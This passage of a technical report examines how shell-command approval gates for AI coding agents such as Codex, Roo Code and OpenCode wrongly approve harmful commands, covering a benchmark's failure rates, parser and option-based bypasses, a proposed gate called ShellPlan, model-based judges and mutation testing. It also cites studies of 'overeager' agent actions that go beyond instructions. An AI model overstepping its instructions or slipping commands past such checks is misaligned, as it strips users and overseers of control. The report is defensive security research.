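In all four wrong approvals for Codex, Gemini CLI and Roo Code, the agent edited a file with a program that the rules allowed for reading. The agents in these sessions were supposed to edit files, so the developers presumably would not have objected. In most of OpenCode's wrong approvals, the agent wrote a file through a redirection. Cline's figure reflects how loosely its fixed guard matches a read-only policy.

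Roo Code's 1.1% and its 45.9% on the attack templates are compatible because the two rates have different denominators. The first is the share of approved commands that broke the rules, and the second is the share of rule-breaking commands that the checker approved. In ordinary work, most proposed commands are harmless, so even a weak checker makes few wrong approvals. If an attacker proposes only harmful commands, the second rate is the relevant one.

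### How far to trust the results

Li has an interest in the outcome because the preprint also proposes his own gate, ShellPlan, and evaluates it on the same suites. Higher failure rates for the existing products strengthen the case for replacing them. The percentages also depend on the reference policy he chose and how many commands of each kind he decided to generate. If he had included more mutations of a construction that Roo Code mishandles, Roo Code's failure rate would have been higher.

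The individual failures are harder to bias, because each consists of a verdict from the vendor's unmodified checker and an effect that Bash produced, and neither depends on the researcher's opinion. So the finding that every checker approved some harmful commands is much firmer than any ranking based on the percentages. A ranking also needs comparable settings, which weren't always available. Cline had no allowlist to configure, and Li had to wrap Roo Code to run it without its editor in the live trials.

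Outsiders can't yet check all of these findings, because Li has withheld the exact inputs for faults that vendors haven't fixed, along with the configuration that triggers some of them. He will publish both once patches are available. For now, the evidence for the parsing and precedence faults is largely his description. The program-behaviour failures are easier to confirm because most of them use options and arguments that the manuals describe, so a team can already test its own checker against those.

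The study also leaves out closed-source products whose terms prohibit automated benchmarking. ParseGap gives no rates for Claude Code, Cursor or GitHub Copilot. These products would not necessarily do better, and the first section described advisories for Claude Code with similar causes.

Other researchers have tested some of these products by hand. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security found several flaws in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's tool for running Claude Code automatically on GitHub. Anthropic fixed each one, and Meged then found another way to obtain secrets. In his account, the gate approved a command because it looked safe, and the workflow published the output by default. ParseGap would not count such a command as a violation because it doesn't treat reading or revealing information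 as a forbidden effect.

### Disclosure and fixes

On 22 November 2026, Li reported the faults privately to OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI, to the teams behind Qwen Code, OpenCode and Cline, and to the maintainers of tree-sitter-bash. He gave them 90 days, until 20 February 2027, before full publication. No vendor appears to have responded publicly or announced a fix. A vendor could still have shipped a fix in an ordinary update whose notes don't mention ParseGap.

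OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex enforces the file and network limits that users set on macOS, Linux and Windows. OpenAI published it on 18 November, four days before the reports went to the vendors, so it shouldn't be read as a reply to the disclosure.

Some of the products may never get a fix. The maintainers of Roo Code and Continue had already archived their projects when Li notified them as a courtesy. Google also deprecated Gemini CLI instead of patching an unrelated flaw in how the agent installs plugins, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

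Roo Code users had a reason to switch tools even before ParseGap. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), a German article on five advisories from mid-October, describes a flaw that makes Roo Code approve a forbidden command automatically. The flaw affects every version up to 3.54.0, which is the last version and the one Li tested, and the article advises users to switch to another tool. The article also lists a flaw in Mistral Vibe that let a hidden command through the approval check. Mistral fixed it in version 2.25.4, available since 12 September. Li also found a way to hide a command from the checker in version 3.1.4, but the article describes the earlier flaw too briefly to tell whether the two are related.

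## How can false allows be reduced without blocking ordinary work?

A checker that sends every command to the user has no false allows, but makes the allowlist pointless. A test therefore also has to measure needless escalations, which are permitted commands that the checker doesn't accept. In the notation of the first section, false allows are the commands in $C \setminus P$, and needless escalations are those in $P \setminus C$.

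Li measured both errors under the read-only profile, using 161 read-only commands and 316 that were not read-only. None were written as attacks.

| Checker | Read-only commands escalated (of 161) | Other commands approved (of 316) |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0 | 219 |
| Qwen Code | 3 | 53 |
| Roo Code | 4 | 12 |
| OpenCode | 4 | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 39 |
| Continue | 18 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 28 | 2 |
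| Codex | 37 | 2 |

Codex escalated about nine times as many harmless commands as Roo Code and wrongly approved a sixth as many of the others. A developer could reasonably prefer either. But the two errors don't always trade off. OpenCode escalated exactly as many commands as Roo Code and wrongly approved four times as many, so it did worse without being any more convenient. (Cline's row comes from its standard built-in check, which Li couldn't match to the policy.)

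Needless escalation also weakens security. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated Codex users switch to a mode with no restrictions, write overly broad allow rules, or approve commands they don't understand. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that starts with `python`, and one had allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

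Adding entries to the allowlist is the easiest way to reduce prompts, but it may replace unnecessary prompts with false allows. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that use add-on instructions, tested Claude Code with extra allow rules, two of them for Python. According to the paper, such rules keep the agent useful but can let more attacks succeed, because the attacks no longer trigger a prompt.

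Four repairs reduce false allows at the source. Each has its own cost in needless escalations:

| Repair | Failure it addresses | Harmless commands it may escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse syntax that the checker doesn't fully support | constructs the checker would have to guess about | lines with loops or unusual quoting |
| List the permitted options of each program | harmful arguments to permitted programs | commands with safe options that nobody listed |
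| Run the parsed command directly | differences between the checker and the shell | commands that need other features of a real shell |
| Keep the sandbox on after approval | approval that removes protection | commands that need access outside the sandbox |

### Refusing unsupported syntax

A checker *fails closed* if it withholds approval whenever it can't determine that a command is safe. To do this with syntax, it accepts only a small set of constructs that it can interpret exactly, and prompts for approval of any line that contains anything else. For the toy grammar, the set would be plain words and `&&`. Searching each line for constructs known to be dangerous would be a denylist for syntax, and it would miss any dangerous construct that its author forgot to list.

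*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues 30 design decisions for the program around a model. It includes the rule that a gate should approve a shell command only if it can read the command exactly, which Joshi's own program doesn't yet meet. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists fail-closed matching among Claude Code's protections for commands that match no rule.

Deny rules, unlike allow rules, should apply even when the checker is unsure whether they match. If it can't tell whether `touch` in a line is a command or a file name, it shouldn't approve the line, and any rule that denies `touch` should apply.

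Jing's experimental gate does not evaluate pipelines, subshells or command substitutions. Of the 65 payloads he tested, 25 had forbidden effects without the gate and none did with it. The gate blocked no harmless payloads. Jing says the need to avoid blocking harmless payloads limited his choice of enforcement rules more than the need to stop harmful ones did.

He also found that loosening a cautious rule can be dangerous. His gate required review for every action in which it found no file path. This looked excessive, but the rule was also catching commands that had a path the gate had missed. When he relaxed the rule, one of these commands went from "ask" to "allow". Testers should therefore rerun all the negative tests after removing a source of needless prompts, including tests that seem unrelated.

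Failing closed would not have stopped the tree-sitter-bash fault described in the previous section, because the parser gave no sign of a problem. It also does not stop a plainly written `sort` command from overwriting a file.

### Listing permitted options

The more detailed grammar for `sort` described earlier is a positive rule, which permits only listed options. A good rule also limits the number of file names and restricts which environment settings may precede the command. ShellPlan, Li's experimental gate, allows only settings for language, time zone and display.

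A variable or wildcard can turn into an option when the shell expands it, so ShellPlan checks the options in the original text and again after expansion, when it also reapplies the developer's deny rules.

A list of options is not enough for Git, because a project's own Git settings can name programs for Git to start. Before running a permitted Git command, ShellPlan reads the settings of every repository in the project folder, including nested ones. It runs the command only if every local setting is on a list of harmless settings.

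Positive rules take work to write and maintain. They will also escalate some harmless commands to the user, because their author won't think of every safe option.

### Running the command that was checked

Even a careful checker can disagree with Bash if Bash receives the original text and parses it again. ShellPlan avoids this by turning the text into a *plan*, checking the plan, and running it without a shell. A plan contains one or more simple commands, each of the form

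$$c = \langle A,\; w_0\, w_1 \cdots w_n,\; R \rangle,$$

where $A$ holds the environment settings, $w_0$ is the program's name, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are its arguments, and $R$ lists any redirections. The name must appear literally in the text, so a variable can't supply it. If an argument contains another command inside `$( )`, that command becomes a smaller plan, which has to pass the same checks.

The earlier example `wc -l notes/*.txt` would go through five steps:

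1. **Compile.** ShellPlan parses the text into a plan with the program `wc` and the arguments `-l` and `notes/*.txt`. If it found a construct outside its subset of Bash, it would escalate.
2. **Authorise.** It checks the program, options, environment settings and redirections against the policy.
3. **Expand.** It replaces `notes/*.txt` with the matching file names. It stops if the value of an unquoted variable contains a wildcard, because Bash would expand that as well.
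4. **Check again.** It repeats the option check on the expanded words and confirms that the `wc` program file is outside the project folder, where an attacker can't have planted it.
5. **Run.** It starts `wc` through `execve`, the operating-system call that takes a program and a ready-made list of arguments.

Here, `wc` receives exactly the words that passed the final check, whereas in the first section the checker approved a command with two arguments and the computer ran one with three.

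The second check, which happens after expansion, can stop a line partway. If a line joins two commands with `&&` and the second command fails this check, the first has already run. This might confuse a developer, but it is safer than running a command that expansion has changed into a different one.

ShellPlan also has to reproduce Bash's behavior, including how it splits words and connects pipelines. Li compared the two on 343 approved commands from recorded agent sessions, and the output matched byte for byte each time, though he found a mismatch in another set.

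Jing's gate avoids the problem of parsing shell text by letting an agent submit a structured request that states the operation, the full paths and the arguments. Approval produces a credential that works once and only for those exact files and arguments, so an altered request fails. But most existing agents produce shell text, so vendors would have to change how their agents request actions.

### What ShellPlan's theorems prove

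Li's first theorem, called single interpretation, covers two cases. If ShellPlan escalates a command, it runs no part of the command and opens none of its redirection targets. If ShellPlan admits a command, every process it starts directly is either a program from the plan that passed all the checks or one of ShellPlan's few fixed read-only checks. None of the command text reaches a shell in either case, which rules out a parser differential between the checker and the shell.

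The first theorem doesn't guarantee that an approved program is harmless. If the option rule for `sort` wrongly permitted the output option, ShellPlan would run the command as approved and overwrite a file.

The second theorem, effect containment, limits the damage a plan can do when every program in it has a positive rule. The only processes that start are then those in the plan, ShellPlan's own checks, and helpers named in trusted settings. Apart from anything those helpers write, the only files that change are permitted redirection targets, temporary files made by `sort`, and the index that Git updates when it reports on a project.

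The second theorem rests on two assumptions:

- **Trusted environment.** As in the first section, the attacker controls only the project's files and the text that the agent reads. Everything else, including the environment settings that ShellPlan inherits, is trustworthy.
- **Predictable programs.** Each listed program, run with permitted options, writes no files and starts no other programs beyond the exceptions above. It also interprets its options in the way the rule expects.

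The theorem proves that if each program is harmless with its permitted options, the whole plan is harmless too, however the commands are combined. Its second assumption is that programs such as `sort` meet this condition, so it leaves unproven much of what a developer wants to know. The result is still valuable because a tester can examine 20 programs one at a time but not every combination of them.

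Besides the option comparison described earlier, Li tested whether permitted settings could make Git start an unexpected program. He ran nine Git subcommands with each of 85 permitted settings, and none of the 765 runs did so. These results apply only to the versions he tested, since an update to Git or `sort` could add an option or change what an existing one does.

Neither theorem rules out an approved command reading a secret, and the second doesn't cover commands that run a project's own code.

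### Keeping the sandbox on

For project code, the best protection is a sandbox that stays on after approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers in Codex, a sandbox that determines what a command can do and an approval policy that determines when Codex must ask the user first. An allow rule affects both layers, as described in the previous section. ShellPlan never changes the sandbox, so its approval can't remove that protection.

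A sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts, because a command that can't do much damage needs less scrutiny. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandboxed shell for Claude Code partly for this reason. The shell restricts access to both files and the network. Anthropic explains that a compromised agent could send out sensitive files if only file access were restricted, and could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access if only the network were.

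Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. A second model reviewed them instead, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped for the user only three times.

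OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends narrow allow rules, such as one for `cargo test`, over a rule for all of Python. This is sensible, but `cargo test` runs whatever tests a Rust project contains, and a Codex allow rule makes the command run outside the sandbox, so even this narrow rule lets project code run unconfined. If the tests work inside the sandbox, Codex can already run them there without asking, so it is better not to add the rule.

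Li connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex, and ShellPlan stopped all five attacks that had succeeded against Codex's own gate in read-only mode. It ran its commands outside Codex's sandbox, under a user account with few privileges. Li didn't test all four repairs together in a real product.

### How much ordinary work does ShellPlan block?

ShellPlan approved none of the 4,174 active attack cases, on which the vendors' checkers had failed to varying degrees. Among the ordinary commands, it escalated 12 of the 161 read-only ones and approved none of the other 316. It approved fewer attacks and escalated fewer harmless commands than Codex, Mistral Vibe and Continue, but Roo Code and four others escalated fewer harmless commands than ShellPlan did.

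ShellPlan did less well on commands from recorded agent sessions. In 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, it admitted 343 of 456 read-only commands (75%), slightly more than Codex. In 12 sessions recorded with OpenHands, another coding agent, it admitted none of the 108 read-only commands. Every OpenHands command began with `cd` to enter the project folder, and ShellPlan doesn't support `cd`.

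Across both groups, ShellPlan escalated 221 of 564 read-only commands, or 39%, compared with 7% of the 161 in the prepared set. `cd` and `nl`, a program that prints a file with line numbers and wasn't on the allowlist, accounted for 198 of the 221. Both look fixable, since a new rule could cover `nl` and ShellPlan could track the current folder as described earlier for attribute grammars. But the OpenHands result shows how much the rate of needless escalations depends on an agent's habits, so a team choosing a gate should replay commands from its own agents before trusting a published percentage.

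The gate is also stricter about editing than about reading. In a mode that permits writing inside the project, ShellPlan allowed only 2 of the 20 attempts to change ordinary project files. Some of the attempts may have used programs that the rules denied anyway, such as the file deletion program.

Li tested whether escalations stop agents from finishing their work by giving ten models 19 tasks under each of four defences. Nine tasks contained attacks, six were standard development work, and four were syntax tasks, whose prompts asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. Nobody was available to approve commands, so every escalation acted as a refusal, though the agent could then try something else.

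| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Standard tasks completed (of 60) | Syntax tasks completed (of 40) | Median gate time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 53 | 40 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 45 | 39 | 2 ms |
| Model-based judge | 6 | 50 | 37 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 1.3 ms |

With ShellPlan, the agents completed 74 of the 100 harmless tasks, compared with 93 when they had no gate. Of the 19 lost tasks, 15 were syntax tasks, which Li had designed to cause refusals. The other four were standard tasks, a difference small enough to be chance. The agents would have completed some of the lost tasks if a user had approved the harmless escalations, but these requests would have interrupted the user.

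### Why smaller models lost more

Six of the ten models were frontier models, and the other four were smaller or mid-tier. ShellPlan affected the two groups very differently.

| Models and tasks | No gate | ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, standard | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Frontier, syntax | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Smaller, standard | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Smaller, syntax | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

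All the models completed every syntax task when there was no gate, so they could all write the requested syntax. ShellPlan refused the first command in each of these tasks, whichever model wrote it. The agent then had to find another command with the same result or use a separate tool for reading files. The frontier models usually managed this and the smaller ones usually didn't, so the gap between them is mostly in recovering from a refusal.

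Restrictions can still hinder strong models, despite the perfect score on standard tasks. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, with and without strict operating-system limits on files, network access and privileges. Every agent completed fewer tasks under the limits, with completion rates falling by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. The rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of Li's six frontier models, fell from 71.9% to 53.9%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop, but its average cost per task rose by 167%.

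Those limits are much broader than ShellPlan's, and they make 7 of the 89 tasks impossible. The agents also received only ordinary error messages, with no warning that a policy was in force. Even so, the results suggest that Li's six standard tasks were too easy to show how much a strict gate hinders difficult work.

Clear refusals might help weaker models. When Codex's reviewer denies an action, OpenAI has it return a reason and tell the agent not to seek the same outcome through a workaround. That instruction is right for a forbidden effect but wrong for a harmless command that a checker can't parse, because the agent should then rewrite the command in simpler syntax. If a gate fails closed, its refusals should therefore distinguish forbidden effects from commands that need simpler syntax.

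Allowing retries also gives a manipulated agent more chances to get a dangerous command approved, so vendors limit them. Codex ends the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode escalates to the user after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total.

### Model-based judges

A *model-based judge* is a language model that decides whether a proposed command should run. In Li's benchmark, the judge let 6 of 90 attacks succeed but completed 87 of the 100 harmless tasks, 13 more than ShellPlan. Nearly all of that advantage came from the syntax tasks, because a language model can interpret shell features that a strict parser refuses. The judge took about six seconds per task, over 4,000 times as long as ShellPlan.

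Unlike an ordinary checker, a judge can also consider what the user asked for. The same command to delete a branch may be right after one request and disastrous after another.

Using a judge involves the same trade-off between false allows and false blocks. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. A quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding a second stage, which reasoned about the actions the first had flagged, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

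Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories. The two companies used different tests, so the figures don't show which judge is better. Trębacz and colleagues also say that people and automated tools misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it should not be treated as a security guarantee.

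Other designs are meant to give the judge fewer decisions or better evidence. *CARE* (2026) applies fixed rules first and sends only borderline commands to a model, which must treat a command as dangerous when it is uncertain. If the program can't interpret the model's answer, it denies the command. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the judge receives a report of what the command did when it ran. If the judge approves, the system keeps the results of that run. The report could reveal a file write that isn't obvious from the command's text, but the judge's instructions include a warning that a lack of network activity doesn't prove a command safe.

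A strict checker and a judge would probably work best in sequence. The checker would approve the commands it can fully account for, in about a millisecond, and the judge would review the rest but couldn't override a deny rule. Most harmless commands with unusual syntax would then get through. The judge would also let some dangerous commands through by mistake, so the sandbox would still matter. Li tested ShellPlan and the judge separately, so the benchmark doesn't show how they would perform together.

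### Limiting what the model can write

*Grammar-constrained decoding* acts earlier, while the model is writing the command. A language model produces text in small pieces and scores every possible next piece. The decoder rules out pieces that the grammar doesn't allow, then chooses from the rest. With the toy grammar, the model could write only `status` after `git`.

NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* reports a test of 13 small models on 299 command-line tasks. Constraining the models' output with grammars raised the average success rate from 62.5% to 75.2%. Qwen3-0.6B improved the most, from 16.7% to 59.2%. A program generated the grammars from help messages and tool descriptions. They mostly helped models that chose the right program but got its syntax wrong.

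On tasks with loops, chained commands and similar constructs, the average barely changed, from 69.4% to 69.0%. Over all 3,887 attempts, the grammars fixed 676 failures but broke 181 attempts that had succeeded without them.

NVIDIA designed its grammars for reliability and says they don't prove that a command is safe. One grammar lets `openssl`, a cryptography program, write to a file the model chooses. In the test setup, if a parser found a syntax error in the constrained command, the model tried again without the grammar. This retry is reasonable for completing tasks, but a command gate must keep its restrictions in place after an error.

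The developer of a gate like ShellPlan could constrain the model's decoder with a grammar containing only the syntax that the gate accepts. A small model couldn't then write unsupported constructs, and might avoid many of the refusals from which it recovers badly. NVIDIA's experiment didn't test this. The developer would need control over the model's token selection, which hosted models often don't offer, and the gate would still have to check each finished command.

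## How much does a passing test suite prove?

A passing suite proves that the checker gave acceptable verdicts on the commands in the suite, on the machine as it was during the run. Any broader claim depends on how well those commands represent all the others. Testers often support such claims with coverage figures.

### What coverage measures leave out

Coverage is the share of items on a list that the tests have exercised. Testers of a command gate can choose from several lists, and even full coverage of one leaves some behavior untested.

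| Items to cover | Full coverage means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar rules | the tests use every rule | every command outside the grammar |
| Impossible token pairs | each pair occurs in some negative test | forbidden lines made entirely of possible pairs |
| Parser states | the tests enter every state and make every transition | shell syntax that the model of the parser lacks |
| Program options | the tests try every documented option | undocumented options and combinations |
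| Forbidden effects | some test produces each effect | other commands with the same effect |

Even a test that covers an option may check only one property. For example, Li's comparison of 1,213 options, described earlier, would not reveal a mistake about what an option does.

The last row of the table has the largest gap. One command that creates `marker.txt` is enough to cover the effect "creates a file", but the denylists Chen and Lin studied missed an average of 98 commands that create files.

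A test can also run part of the checker without verifying the result. Of the 15 tests that GitHub requires, two check only that the parser doesn't crash on malformed text, so a parser that returned the wrong command name would pass both. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) lists coverage measures for access policies, such as the percentage of policies that the test requests involve. It also lists the *mutant-killing ratio*, which measures how well tests detect faults.

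### Planting faults in the checker

To calculate this ratio, a tester copies the checker, introduces one small fault into the copy and runs the suite. If at least one test fails, the suite has detected the fault. If they all pass, the suite lacks a test for it. The tester repeats this with other faults and reports the share detected. This method, called *mutation testing*, helps to find gaps in the suite, whereas the word and rule mutation described earlier changes commands to help find faults in the checker.

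Suppose a correct checker for the toy grammar passes these five tests:

1. `ls notes && cat a.txt && git status` (allow)
2. `touch marker.txt` (ask or deny)
3. `ls notes && touch marker.txt` (ask or deny)
4. `ls notes; touch marker.txt` (ask or deny)
5. `cat ../diary.txt` (ask or deny)

The tester then plants six faults, one at a time:

| Planted fault | Test that fails |
|---|---|
| stops reading at the first `&&` | 3 |
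| stops reading at the first `;` | 4 |
| doesn't check whether a path is inside the project | 5 |
| refuses `git status` | 1 |
| accepts any word after `git` | none |
| stops reading at the first `>` | none |

The first test uses every grammar rule, so the suite has full rule coverage, but it detects only four of the six faults. Two added negative tests, `git notes` and `ls notes > marker.txt`, would detect the other two.

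*Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes standard faults for access policies. Some turn a permission into a prohibition or the reverse. Another adds a rule, to test the default decision for requests that no rule covers. This fault is important for an allowlist because the default applies to every program that isn't on the list. If someone added a rule that allows `date`, all five toy tests would still pass. No finite suite can detect every extra rule, but a checker is fast enough for a tester to try the name of every program installed on the machine.

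A few faults escape negative tests because "ask" and "deny" both count as passes. Suppose a planted fault deletes the policy's deny rule for `touch`. No allow rule covers `touch`, so the verdict changes from "deny" to "ask" and the test still passes. This matters for agents such as OpenCode, which turn "ask" into "allow" when they run unattended. A tester who wants to protect deny rules therefore needs some tests that accept only "deny".

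### How well do suites detect planted faults?

*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), a paper on software that controls agents' use of tools, reports switching off five protections one at a time and running 43 tests each time. Each change made between 2 and 15 tests fail. According to the paper, five such faults are too few to show that a suite is adequate, but they are more informative than a large number of passing tests.

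Planting faults can also reveal flaws in the tool being tested. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to extract access policies from text and a verifier to check them. The researchers planted eight kinds of fault in the policies and discovered a gap in the verifier that they had shipped without noticing. After they fixed it, the verifier detected at least 98.7% of the structural faults in each of five runs. That figure probably overstates the verifier's performance, since they had just repaired it using the same kinds of fault.

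In a much larger study, *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted 1,084 faults in the specifications of ten systems and compared four test suites over 29,601 agent runs. In each system, several agents pass work to each other, and each agent has tools it may use and tools it may not. The table gives the share of detectable faults each suite caught.

| Suite | Faults that changed which tools or agents ran (983) | Faults that let an agent make a forbidden call (177) |
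|---|---|---|
| Quick checks near the starting agent | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| One task per agent, plus one tool use | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| Random tenth of all tests | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| All tests | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is 100% by design, because the researchers counted a fault as detectable only if at least one test in the full set caught it. They built the other three suites to approximate common practice, so the exact gaps depend on their choices, but the reason for the gaps is more general. A suite made up mostly of ordinary tasks rarely tests forbidden actions, so it can't show that a prohibition has disappeared. In the full set, 248 of the 403 tests try to make an agent use a tool it must not use.

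Kahani and Bagherzadeh emphasise the lower detection rate for faults that removed a restriction, which was only 19% to 28% in the three smaller suites. This is weaker evidence about safety than it appears because, by the paper's own definition, these faults removed a prohibition without adding a permission, so the tool stayed unavailable, as it did when the deny rule for `touch` was deleted. The 177 faults in the last column did let forbidden calls through.

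Some misses in this study also happened because the agent never tried the forbidden call. Someone testing a command gate can avoid this problem by giving the command text directly to the checker.

### No failures in 348 commands

Random sampling supports a numerical claim about commands that nobody tested. Suppose a checker fails on a fraction $p$ of some population of commands, and a tester draws $n$ of them independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result:

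$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In Li's replay of recorded agent sessions, ShellPlan approved 348 commands. Five of them updated Git's index, which the policy treats as an exception, and none of the others broke the read-only rules. The formula gives an upper bound of 3/348, or 0.86%. Li reports 1.09%, which matches another standard formula, the Wilson interval. With no failures, its upper end is

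$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{1.96^2}{348+1.96^2} \approx 1.09\%.$$

Most of the difference comes from using 1.96, the value for a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves only 2.5% above the upper end. Both answers are legitimate, but they assume that the 348 commands are independent, which they aren't. The commands came from 44 sessions in 12 software projects, and an agent tends to repeat itself within a session. Treating each session as one observation gives a bound of about 7% on the share of sessions with a wrong approval. This bound is still optimistic, because several sessions came from the same project.

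The replays also didn't always match the original sessions. Li recalculated the bound using only commands from before the first mismatch in each session. Under the strictest definition of a match, 58 commands remained and the bound rose to 6.21%.

A program can pass every test in a suite and still have a fault. ShellPlan's 343 exact matches with Bash, described earlier, put an upper bound of 0.87% on its mismatch rate. Li then tried 1,523 commands from a public collection. ShellPlan approved 434 of them, and one produced the wrong output because a command inside `$( )` didn't receive its input. That is a rate of 0.23%, well within the bound, so the first result was statistically sound even though ShellPlan already had the fault.

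### Why this doesn't bound an attacker's success

The bound applies to commands drawn at random from the same population, but an attacker can choose any command. Suppose a checker wrongly approves a construction that occurs once in a million ordinary commands. A random sample of 348 would miss it 99.97% of the time, but an attacker who knows about it can use it deliberately. An attacker could exploit the tree-sitter-bash fault described earlier in the same way.

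The bound isn't reassuring even against someone who guesses at random. With a failure rate of $p$, the chance of finding at least one failure in $m$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^m$. If $p$ were 0.86%, someone making a hundred attempts would have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure.

ShellPlan approved none of the 4,174 attack cases, but these aren't a random sample of attacks, so applying the same formula would give a misleadingly low 0.07%.

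*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the simple statistics hold for a fuzzer that ignores the program's responses, but not for one that uses them to choose its next inputs, because that fuzzer's chance of finding a fault changes during the run. *STADS* (2018) treats testing like a survey of species, in which the rate of new discoveries helps to estimate how much remains undiscovered. Its estimates apply fairly well to another run of the same length with the same program, fuzzer and starting inputs, but not to a person who searches the checker's source code for a mistake.

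### ShellPlan's three audits

A deliberate search by someone with access to the code is therefore better evidence about attackers than a random sample. Li audited three successive versions of ShellPlan by reading the code line by line and fuzzing it against Bash.

| Round | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 root causes, 8 of them security faults |
| 2 | 18 root causes, 6 of them security faults |
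| 3 | one security fault involving Git's data, and one difference from Bash |

The second round found more root causes than the first, so a team that stopped after fixing the first 15 would have been far from finished. One class of second-round fault let someone replace a folder with a link after ShellPlan had authorised a command but before the command ran. A test that leaves the files unchanged between those two steps would never expose this.

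The test results looked much better by the third round, when none of Li's 43 new security tests, 21 of them active, got past the read-only rules. But the audit also found that, in the mode that permits writing inside the project, ShellPlan failed to recognise one unusual folder arrangement as Git data and so allowed changes to Git's settings there. Such settings can make Git start other programs. ShellPlan's other checks prevented this in all 52 follow-up commands, while Bash started a planted program in 20 of them.

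The 4,174 attack cases could not have exposed this fault, because ShellPlan ran them under read-only rules. Security faults fell from eight to six to one over three rounds, which is encouraging but doesn't predict what a fourth round would find. The count depends on how hard the auditor looks and where, and the same person designed the gate and led the search. Some attacks came from language models instead. They produced 207 active commands, and ShellPlan approved none of them.

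### Testing structured tool calls

Agents also act through *structured tool calls*, in which the model names a function, such as `send_email`, and fills in its arguments. The gate receives the arguments already separated, so it has no shell text to parse incorrectly. A suite still tests only some of the possible calls, and calls that are normal individually may be harmful in sequence.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure what existing safety tests for such agents miss. Their tool, SafeAudit, gives a language model a list of the available functions and asks for realistic sequences of calls that could go wrong. The error might occur when the agent looks something up, acts, or fails to check the result. SafeAudit generated 25 such sequences for each environment (a set of functions for email or travel, for example) and turned each into 20 concrete tasks.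 In one example, a user asks the agent to forward financial documents to "the billing head". The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the documents to the contractor because that name came first.

To measure coverage, the researchers converted each existing test into a rule that would prevent the failure it exposed. They reduced these to between 7 and 20 rules per environment and added them to the agent's instructions one at a time. After each addition, they removed the new tasks that the agent handled safely. The *uncovered rate* is the share of new tasks that the agent still handled unsafely once all the rules were added.

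The paper applied its method to three benchmarks with four environments each. For the three agents in the main experiment, the uncovered rate ranged from 5.6% to 78.0%. The paper summarises this as more than 20% of unsafe behaviour missed. In one missed pattern, an agent replied to the correct invoice but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email.

The uncovered rate depends partly on the agent. In the health environment, it was 69.6% with GPT-4o-mini and 13.4% with GPT-5. The generator was also told to discard patterns that simple rules would block, which raises the rate. The rate therefore can't be used to estimate how much of all unsafe behaviour the benchmarks miss. A language model judged which runs were unsafe, with a reported accuracy of 91.5%, so the lowest rates are about as large as the judge's error rate. Still, the study shows that an agent can follow every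 lesson from a benchmark and fail on new tasks with the same functions.

A command-gate tester could use the method by fixing every fault the suite has found, then searching again with a different generator. Any new failures would show what the suite had missed.

*Ajar* offers another way to test structured calls. At several points during a task, it presents calls that the task doesn't need, so it can detect a defence that becomes more permissive as the work proceeds. It also weights wrong approvals by their potential harm, whereas an unweighted pass rate would count them all equally. An unnecessary read that the user could easily undo counts 1, while an irreversible payment counts 27.

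### When to run the tests again

A test result applies to particular versions of several programs, and most of them change without any action by the checker's authors.

| What changed | What may now be wrong | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| The checker | any verdict | the whole suite |
| Its parser library | where the checker divides a line | the whole suite, plus new mutated commands |
| The shell | the expected answers | the commands themselves, with their effects monitored |
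| An approved program | what its options do | that program's option and effect tests |
| The rules or written policy | verdicts and expected answers | the whole suite, after regenerating the expected answers |

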